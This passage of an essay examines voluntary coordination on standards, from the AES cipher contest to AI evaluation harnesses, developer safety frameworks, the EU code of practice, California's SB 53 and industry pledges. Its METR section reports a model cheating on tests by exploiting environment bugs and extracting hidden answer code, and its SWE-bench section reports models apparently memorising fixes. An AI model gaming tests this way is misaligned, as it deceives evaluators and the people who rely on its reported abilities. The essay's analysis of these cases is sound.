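The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the strongest of the four cases for voluntary coordination. An encryption algorithm scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and two parties must use the same algorithm to exchange scrambled data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. According to the summary of a later NIST study, the agency had decided by 1993 that faster computers and better code-breaking methods were making DES vulnerable.

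NIST ran an open contest to replace it. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, reported that the process began in January 1997, and that there were 15 candidates by August 1998, which a trial period reduced to five. In October 2000 NIST picked Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers. NIST said in its December 2001 announcement that it and leading cryptographers had found all five finalists highly secure, and that Rijndael offered the best combination of security, performance, efficiency and flexibility. The design teams presumably favoured their own entries. One losing team included the well-known cryptographer Bruce Schneier.

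Before AES, private companies widely used DES and a strengthened variant called Triple DES. AES was meant for US government bodies, and NIST wrote on a question-and-answer page at the time that it expected others to adopt it voluntarily. Private firms therefore faced no fine for using something else, and they paid no royalties for using AES. NIST later reported that private industry had adopted AES widely. It also announced that a study done for the agency had estimated the economic benefit at $250 billion or more over about 20 years.

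According to CyberScoop's *NIST estimates $250 billion economic impact from its encryption standard*, that figure comes from a survey of people who use encryption or build it into products, who were asked what it would have cost industry to develop and adopt a strong successor to DES without NIST. Some of that cost would have been for designing and checking a cipher rather than matching other firms, so the figure isn't a measure of coordination. Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, doubted that the benefit ran into the billions, because cryptographers would have produced other algorithms that people would have accepted and used. But he agreed that having one algorithm that everyone uses and trusts is worth vastly more than it cost.

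Schneier's objection supports the coordination view in one respect. If firms would have accepted other algorithms, then several were good enough, and Rijndael's security alone can't explain why so many firms chose it. A firm that cared only about security could have picked any of the five finalists. NIST's decision made Rijndael the obvious choice for firms that wanted to exchange data with others.

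Quality and trust are still part of the explanation. Rijndael had advantages in speed and flexibility, and cryptographers had years during the contest to look for flaws in it. Many firms can't judge a cipher and may have taken NIST's choice as expert advice. Government purchasing is another possible cause. A software company that sells to federal agencies has to support AES anyway, and offering a different cipher to everyone else would cost extra. Federal purchasing therefore works like a subsidy for AES, even though private firms don't have to adopt it.

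Researchers could separate these causes by looking at firms that don't need to match anyone else's encryption, such as those that have no government customers and encrypt only their own stored files. If these firms adopted AES as quickly as firms that regularly exchange encrypted data, the more likely explanation is that they trusted NIST or the contest, or that AES came with the software they bought.

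The move away from DES is easier to explain. The gap in quality kept growing as DES became easier to break, and it would eventually have exceeded any firm's tolerance, whatever NIST did. But without a common successor, firms might have kept using a dangerously weak cipher for years or switched to several incompatible ones. On the invented scale, a firm whose partners all use DES leaves alone only when the gap is above 11, but firms that know where the others are going can move together once it is above 1. NIST's choice of a successor made it much easier for firms to move to the same cipher.

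## AI evaluation standards that developers would rank differently

Two AI developers can run the same test in different ways and publish scores that look comparable but aren't. This mismatch is harder to notice than one between ciphers, which firms discover quickly because neither can read the other's messages. Besides the model, a score depends on the software around it, the instructions it receives and the rules for marking its answers. Whoever runs the test must choose these, and a choice that suits one developer may cause another to lose its lead.

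### Two ways to run ARC-AGI-3

The non-profit ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, to measure how well AI models learn in unfamiliar situations. A model has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing it. It scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with human players.

A model can only play through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's new model with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features built by the model's own developer to preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long records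 of play. The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did, since Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness when its reasoning effort was set to none.

OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions and 38.3% with both memory features on. OpenAI pointed out that its own products use the features and recommended comparing models on tests that use them too.

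ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that identical software makes comparisons between developers fair, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games without special help. A researcher may want to know how models perform with the same minimal software, whereas a customer may care more about how each performs with the software its developer supplies. Both sides have a point, so the merits don't determine which result should be the headline figure.

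In July, the choice of harness also affected which developer looked best. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 30.2% on games that ARC Prize keeps largely private, the highest score at the time. Sol scored 7.8%. If OpenAI's settings had improved that score in the same proportion as on the public games, Sol would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5, though Opus 5 might have improved as well. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a software supplier claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the supplier's own harness. If every developer could use its best harness, several models might score close to 100%, and the test could no longer rank them.

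On these numbers, Anthropic had reason to prefer the official harness and OpenAI its own settings, but customers could compare their models only under the same rules. Alder and Birch faced the same battle of the sexes, provided that the developer in second place wants a comparison at all. With 7.8% against 30.2%, OpenAI might have preferred that customers have no common score. The official harness would then have been outside OpenAI's acceptable range, as protocol C was outside Birch's.

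By September, Astra led with either harness, so the choice of harness affected only its margin. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, eight times Sol's 7.8%, and 99.9% with the other, nearly thirteen times Sol's score. Only the first comparison is like with like, because Sol was also tested with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI relied on the 99.9% when it declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and that the mismatched comparison spread widely, including in The Next Web's own launch coverage. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was a general intelligence.

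ARC Prize now publishes both results, each with a label. This gives OpenAI part of what it wanted, though ARC Prize hasn't said that OpenAI's complaint was the reason.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that its tests had caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tried with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or does something the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

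| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Developers whose models seldom cheat should favour METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. Suppose one model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. It scores 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the marker discards those four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A rival that never cheats and solves four of the ten scores 40% under every rule, so it comes first only if cheating counts as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under METR's usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude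 Mythos.

A developer may also want different rules for different audiences. A long time horizon impresses customers, but it may suggest that a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. METR was assessing whether Sol could fully automate AI research, and in that assessment a developer eager to release its model would be better off with a time horizon of 11.3 hours than one of 270 hours.

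METR's rule makes sense for customers, who want the work done rather than a trick that passes the test. But it may understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research.

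METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so developers would have to agree on the instructions, as well as on how to score cheating, to make results comparable. Still, a rule that an evaluator adopted before seeing the results has a clear advantage, because nobody could have chosen it to favour a particular model.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

For about eighteen months, developers used the same programming test, though no regulator had chosen it. OpenAI released the test, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 with 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. Developers began regularly reporting their scores when they announced new models.

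Even then, developers didn't all run quite the same test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the problems for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, leaving out those that wouldn't run reliably. Epoch, a research organisation that runs the test itself, thinks such omissions make very little difference. But scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use.

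That same month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of the problems or their official fixes, which suggested that the models had seen this material in training.

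If OpenAI is right, about 82 of the 500 problems were extremely hard or impossible to solve fairly. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. Five months later, Anthropic reported 96.0% for Opus 5, so it passed at least 62 of them on average. The model may have memorized the fixes or guessed what the hidden tests required, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. Whatever the explanation, a few extra points at that level are weak evidence of greater programming skill.

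Some of the hidden tests were also too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the twelve software projects reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them.

Other organisations followed OpenAI only in part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, gave a score for SWE-bench Verified but left it out of the main summary table, which started with a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the centre moved its public dashboard to Pro as developers were making the same change. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models, though its reason was that scores had bunched near the top. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the best three models between 96.2% and 97.0%.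 Unlike a plug design, which still works after millions of people have used it, a test becomes less useful as models learn the answers or all come close to full marks.

OpenAI had recommended Pro as the replacement, much as NIST had named a successor to its old cipher, but OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting the test, since Anthropic's July figures gave Sol 64.6% on Pro and Opus 5 79.2%. But a separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. These findings make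 poor quality a better explanation for Pro's decline than OpenAI's self-interest. Scale AI, which created Pro, released a checked version with 642 tasks in September, according to the coding-software vendor Morph.

A developer can switch tests much more easily than a broadcaster could switch colour television systems. It can publish old and new scores together for as long as it likes, as Anthropic did with four versions of SWE-bench. Under the tolerance rule, a developer that adds a better test loses almost no compatibility, so even a small improvement can be worth adopting. This makes lock-in unlikely, but it also puts developers under less pressure to settle on a single test.

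### Comparability against a flattering score

Anthropic's system card contains some evidence that a developer will follow a common rule even when the rule hurts it. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Opus 5 lost marks at its highest effort settings because it made more changes than the task required. A brief instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the lost performance, but Anthropic reported the results without that instruction. The card's summary table also shows Opus 5 behind Sol on three tests.

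These concessions did Anthropic little harm, since Opus 5 still beat Sol on FrontierCode and Anthropic led most of the long results table. On Toolathlon, another test, Anthropic kept the official tasks and marking but used its own harness, and two of its older models scored about three points higher than on the public leaderboard. Anthropic attributes the whole gap to runs in which the official harness produced no record of an attempt, which the leaderboard counts as failures. Anthropic explains this in the card, but a reader who looked only at the scores might overestimate those two models against rivals on the leaderboard.

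OpenAI's launch of Astra is stronger evidence that developers want flattering scores. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared saved copies of the launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five published figures, mostly in Astra's favour, though two Anthropic scores went up. A draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published page gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's table lists Astra at 98.6% with maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower setting, so OpenAI may have replaced the maximum-effort score with the best score from any setting. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on how they are run.

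Whether a developer gains by adopting the other's protocol depends partly on how many customers notice a mismatch. The original table for Alder and Birch gave both developers 0 when their protocols differed, which assumes that every customer notices. Suppose only a share *q* of customers notice, and the rest take each developer's number at face value. If Alder reports under A and Birch under B, Birch gets 5(1 − *q*), because the customers who don't notice are as impressed as if B were the common test. Joining Alder on A would still give Birch 3, so Birch does better by joining only if *q* is above 40%. The same threshold applies to Alder when Birch uses B.

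If fewer than 40% notice, each developer uses its preferred protocol whatever the other does, so there is no coordination problem. With *q* at 20%, each gets a payoff of 4 from a mismatch. The developers benefit, but their customers have to choose between products using numbers that aren't comparable.

AI developers seem to use the same tests more readily than the same methods of running them. Readers can easily see whether a company has reported a well-known test, but they have to look through footnotes to find out which harness it used or which tasks it left out. Developers therefore appear to gain enough from comparability to use the same tests, including some on which their models do worse than their rivals', but not enough to give up control over the settings. This judgement rests mainly on evidence from two companies over a few months of 2026, most of it from their own publications.

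### Guidance from governments and industry

A public body could specify how to run and score a test, but the guidance so far mostly hasn't. In a 2025 outline for a standard on AI testing, NIST didn't expect to prescribe specific methods because they were changing so fast. It also expected to have no more influence over the finished standard than a typical contributor. By contrast, when NIST picked a cipher, it gave firms a single choice they could all adopt.

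Developers have tried to influence this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing leading AI developers, published a report on third-party testing in 2025 that described its members' existing practices. In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models and cited its own series of reports as a record of suitable practices. A standard based on what firms already do would require few changes from them, and the fewest from the firms whose practices it copied.

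NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has released more detailed draft guidance on automated tests for public comment. NIST (2026) reports that a meeting with foreign institutes and industry in December 2025 produced a preliminary consensus on good practice. The international network of public institutes then completed its own guidance in July. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the network's guidance is meant for third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses. The UK AI Security Institute expects it to make evaluations easier to compare.

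Publication doesn't show that anyone uses the guidance, which had been out for less than three months by early October 2026. Reports in which separate evaluators cite it and use the same settings would be better evidence. Its reach may also be limited, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) lists the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union among its members, but not China, whose developer DeepSeek has the second-highest score on Vals AI's list for SWE-bench Verified.

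Developers let public institutes test their models. Anthropic's system card, for instance, includes the UK AI Security Institute's results on Opus 5's hacking skills. The public learns something about one model's risks from such tests, but the tests alone don't give developers a common scoring rule.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a more promising example. NIST plans standardized, independent evaluations on blind data, meaning questions that the developers haven't seen. If NIST runs every model itself with the same harness, developers can't pick flattering settings or train on the answers. They could choose only whether to take part and which results to advertise.

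### Evaluators without a regulator's powers

ARC Prize and METR can choose their own scoring rules, but they can't make a developer submit a model, and they can't control how the developer quotes the results. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of their review, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to publish can't easily impose a scoring rule that the developer rejects.

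This weakness makes the cases useful for studying compliance, since a developer that follows ARC Prize's rules isn't doing so to avoid a fine from it. The developer may want to look good or please customers, as well as make its scores comparable. The cases can't show how developers would respond to a regulator, whose choice would probably attract more attention than a non-profit's and could come with penalties, so a developer that insists on its own harness today might accept an official one.

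An evaluator's popularity doesn't give developers a duty to follow it either. Raz's service conception doesn't require an authority to hold public office, so a private evaluator could in principle qualify if deferring to it helped developers act better on their own reasons. But OpenAI had a reasonable case for its preferred settings, and it would have wronged nobody by publishing a clearly labelled result under them. Presenting 99.9% beside 7.8% without mentioning the harness, however, misleads readers, and it would be just as wrong if ARC Prize had never recommended a harness.

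A regulator could act on that duty without deciding which harness is best. It could require any company that advertises a score to state the harness, the reasoning setting and how cheating was treated, and to keep all three the same for every model in a comparison. More customers would then notice when two scores were measured differently. In Alder and Birch's case, once more than 40% of customers noticed, each developer would again do better by using the other's standard.

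## Why AI developers adopt or refuse common safety rules

A test score has no practical effect until somebody decides what a developer must do when a model reaches it. So far the leading AI developers have mostly decided this for themselves, in published policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards required above them. Governments and industry groups also want shared rules. Developers have signed some of these and refused others, and their choices suggest some of their reasons.

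### Where three developers draw the line

The UK government encouraged developers to publish safety policies before it hosted a summit in November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares three of the resulting systems. Anthropic has used AI Safety Levels, OpenAI rates capabilities as High or Critical, and Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels. All three run some kind of early-warning test and name the body that decides how to respond to the results.

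OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have fairly close thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons. The table paraphrases frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025, Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic's June 2026 report on its Mythos 5 model.

| Developer | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher threshold covers novel weapons | Stronger protection against theft of the model and against misuse |
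| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices in making known threats. Critical: help to experts in making dangerous new ones | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add severe expected harm | Tighter security, and a review of the safety case before general release |

OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

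Many of these differences are choices within an acceptable range. For example, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. Another baseline year would work too, provided every developer used it. The number of levels and their names matter even less. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares such frameworks with international standards for risk management and identifies areas where they converge and diverge.

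The timing of safeguards makes a bigger difference to cost. A developer that needs them only before release can keep training while it builds them, but one that needs them during development may have to stop. Developers also differ in how firmly they promise to stop. Mengesha says the policies firmly commit developers to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. That is now too strong for Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that pauses while its rivals continue falls behind, so no choice of wording or baseline would settle a disagreement about whether to pause.

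Some of these policies make one developer's caution depend on another's. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has proposed allowing lower safeguards if another developer crosses a threshold without them, and OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. If Alder and Birch both had such a clause, each might keep its safeguards for as long as the other did. But if they defined the threshold differently, Alder could conclude that Birch had crossed it without safeguards, while Birch thought it was still below the threshold. Alder would relax its own safeguards, and Birch would do the same in response. A shared definition could prevent this even if it wasn't the best one available.

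Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of AI developers' plans. Each developer would file in advance what it would do in a given scenario, and could forfeit a bond if it failed to act. Filing would create common knowledge of the plans among those with access to the registry. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because vagueness gives them bargaining power with regulators and rivals.

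A shared threshold doesn't remove uncertainty about the danger itself. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change in which cooperation collapsed when people didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay. In an invented example where the threshold is known, a disaster would cost two firms, Alder and Birch, 4 each, and each can spend either 1 or nothing on safeguards. Both know that spending 2 in total will prevent the disaster and that anything less won't. Each does best to spend 1 if it expects the other to, and nothing otherwise, so this is a stag hunt.

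Now suppose the total needed could be anything from 0 to 5, with every amount equally likely. Each unit of spending reduces the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.8 to each developer but costs the spender 1. Neither developer therefore spends anything, whatever it expects the other to do. Yet if both spent one unit each, their expected loss would be 3.4 each instead of 4. Uncertainty about the total has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Announcing a spending rule won't change this unless the regulator knows more about the danger than the developers do or can penalize those that don't spend. An expected penalty just above 0.2 would be enough.

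It is hard to say why the three developers chose such similar thresholds. They may have copied one another so that outsiders could compare their thresholds, or consulted the same experts and reached the same conclusions. Early drafts and internal discussions would help show which, especially if they revealed that a developer had changed its preferred threshold to match a rival's.

### Europe's code of practice

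The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Thirteen independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that gives these companies one way to show they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories, plus one company that had signed only one chapter.

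| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM; Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs; and eleven others (WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta) |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

DeepSeek and the other leading Chinese developers aren't on the list either. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories at the launch in August 2025, so the list has since shrunk. Accexible was on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but was gone by September. The large developers that signed at the start are still on it.

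In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta complained of legal uncertainty and argued that the code went beyond the AI Act. The Commission had already said that signatories could opt out of chapters, so Meta could have signed only the parts it accepted (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). xAI took that option two weeks later, saying it supported AI safety but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025).

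Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a legal benefit. The European Commission and a board of national representatives have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promises signatories greater trust and tells other companies to show compliance by other means. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

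Even a modest reduction in the fine could make signing worthwhile. The AI Act allows fines on these companies of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If it had a 10% chance of that fine and signing would reduce the fine by a fifth, signing would save it €12 million on average. On this calculation, the developer should sign, whatever its rivals do, if following the code costs less than €12 million more than complying in its own way.

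The list of signatories supports this explanation. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, signed, as did OpenAI, but it has little need to match OpenAI's safety practices, so coordination among leading developers can't explain its signature. A small company may sign partly for publicity, though, and the safety chapter probably places no burden on Fastweb. xAI signed only part of the code, which also looks more like a judgement about the merits and burden of each chapter than an attempt to match its rivals, most of which signed all three.

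The timing of developers' decisions is weaker evidence of their reasons. Several announced within about two weeks of one another, which could be because each was waiting to see what the rest did or because the Commission had asked existing providers to sign before August 1. Fines weren't an immediate threat, since the Commission couldn't enforce the rules until August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

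Meta's later behaviour suggests that firms can be more willing to sign a code when fines are close. In July 2026, it signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, and PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* reports that fines were due to apply five days later. Google had also signed, while warning that more regulation could harm European competitiveness. The European Commission names Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the other signatories. Meta may have found this code easier to accept because it doesn't cover copyright or dangerous capabilities, so we can't attribute the change entirely to fines.

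The legal benefit best explains why companies signed the general-purpose code, while disagreement with its content best explains Meta's refusal and xAI's selective signature. Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company follows it, so to measure its effect on safety, researchers would need to know whether signatories changed their practices and whether Meta meets the same legal duties in some other way. The first fines would also show how much leniency signatories get in practice.

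### Counting operations

Governments also have to decide which developers a safety rule covers. The EU and California both base this on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As *Meta Refuses to Sign EU's Voluntary AI Safety Guidelines* explains, the EU treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and the safety chapter is for their providers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

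A common way to estimate the number of operations used in training is to multiply the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted during training) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's.

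Models don't change in any special way when their training compute crosses the EU's or California's threshold. The EU could have chosen 2 × 10²⁵ and California 8 × 10²⁵, and developers would have known just as clearly whether the rules applied to them. Legislators may have chosen powers of ten because they are easy to remember. The exact figures are therefore partly arbitrary, but the tenfold gap between them matters because the lower threshold covers developers with much smaller budgets. If a developer's training runs grew fourfold each year, the developer would reach California's threshold about 20 months after the EU's.

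Any model above California's threshold is also above the EU's, and its developer can obey both laws. A developer can also tell whether the law covers its model without knowing which threshold its rivals prefer. The thresholds therefore don't create a battle of the sexes for developers, and coordination can't explain why a developer whose model is above the threshold complies.

A clear threshold can still help developers that fear falling behind, because each can tell which of its rivals have the same duties. McAdams's green poles worked in a similar way by making a rule about the size of roads easy to apply. But training computation is a poor measure of danger. A model can improve a lot through better data or more computation when it answers questions, and a developer that wants to avoid the rules can stop just short of the threshold. A cluster of models slightly below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ would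 be evidence of such avoidance, but many developers no longer publish how much computation they use.

### California's disclosure law

SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to developers above the computation threshold with annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, which can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company is 600 times as large, although California could penalize a developer for several violations.

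*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains that policymakers who act before they have enough evidence may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. The law lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

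SB 53 deliberately leaves the choice of standard to each developer. Alder could set a strict threshold for dangerous biological knowledge and Birch a loose one, and both could comply. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes and explains the change. The law therefore didn't stop Anthropic from weakening its pause pledge in February, and it gives developers no common threshold to coordinate on.

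California could still provide one as it implements the law. Singer and colleagues list unsettled questions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They expect the early answers to shape the state's approach for years. For instance, if officials asked every developer to describe its biological threshold in the same terms, the frameworks would be easier to compare, and developers would have less room to claim that their rivals were less careful. New York and Illinois have similar laws, so California's choice might spread.

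Most of what SB 53 requires was already common among the largest developers, which had published frameworks before it passed. Firms don't need the threat of a large fine to meet a duty that is easy to meet. The law's main effect on these developers may be to make it harder for them to stop publishing frameworks or to ignore the ones they have published. Researchers could test the law's effect by comparing how these frameworks changed after it took effect in January 2026 with how those of developers just below its thresholds changed. If both groups' frameworks improved equally, the law probably wasn't the cause.

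Developers seem to value having one rule instead of several. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses. OpenAI proposed writing the main parts of state laws, including California's, into federal law and then preventing states from making their own rules. A single rule would save developers the cost of complying with several states' laws. The proposal would also stop states from demanding more later, so OpenAI stood to gain even if no rival changed its behaviour.

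### The White House accord and other pledges

Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised to adopt internal controls over their models' capabilities and behaviour, give the responsible staff enough power, bring in independent assessors, and have an independent committee of the board review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

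The companies later agreed on dates. After meeting with officials on December 3, they said they would form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and said they would "aim to" have their board committees meet by then. But each company can apparently still set its own minimum. Alder and Birch could both hire auditors on time and ask them to check entirely different things.

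This freedom may explain why Meta signed. It had refused the EU's general-purpose code, and in November it did not join another pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten companies backed the call. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down systems that go wrong, and develop and follow common technical standards.

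| | EU general-purpose code | EU content code | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | Signed | Not signed |

If developers signed mainly because they expected their rivals to sign, they would probably move together more often than they have. Meta did not sign the general-purpose code, although most of its rivals did. It joined the content code just before fines applied, and joined the accord when the president was asking and the terms were loose. Cost and political pressure fit this record better than coordination does, but four pledges are too few to rule out any explanation.

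Political pressure can be considerable even without a statute. TechCentral reports that in June 2026 the US commerce secretary placed two of Anthropic's models under export controls days after their launch, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide for about two weeks. After that, a company may think it wise to sign a nominally voluntary accord. Fear of new federal legislation is a less likely motive, because Trump opposes such legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball.

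Coordination may matter more in carrying out the accord than in signing it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that developers were "moving together as one". If one signatory misses the December deadline and the others postpone their audits, that will suggest each firm's commitment depended on the others'. If the others go ahead, they probably have their own reasons for wanting auditors, such as reassuring customers or defending themselves in court. Alex Pascal, who directs a technology policy centre at Harvard, doubts that pledges will be enough. He told NPR that reducing the risks takes legal liability, regulation and a change in the race that drives unsafe decisions.

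Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more hopeful and sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. The accord may also bind its signatories as a promise, but only to what its wording says. A company that promised to "aim" for a January meeting and held it in March might not have broken its promise.

Other pledges are even vaguer. On December 4, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies met King Charles to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A company could sincerely support this without knowing what to do differently or what its rivals would do. The principles aren't meant to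 shape future regulation, so they are unlikely to settle any developer's expectations.

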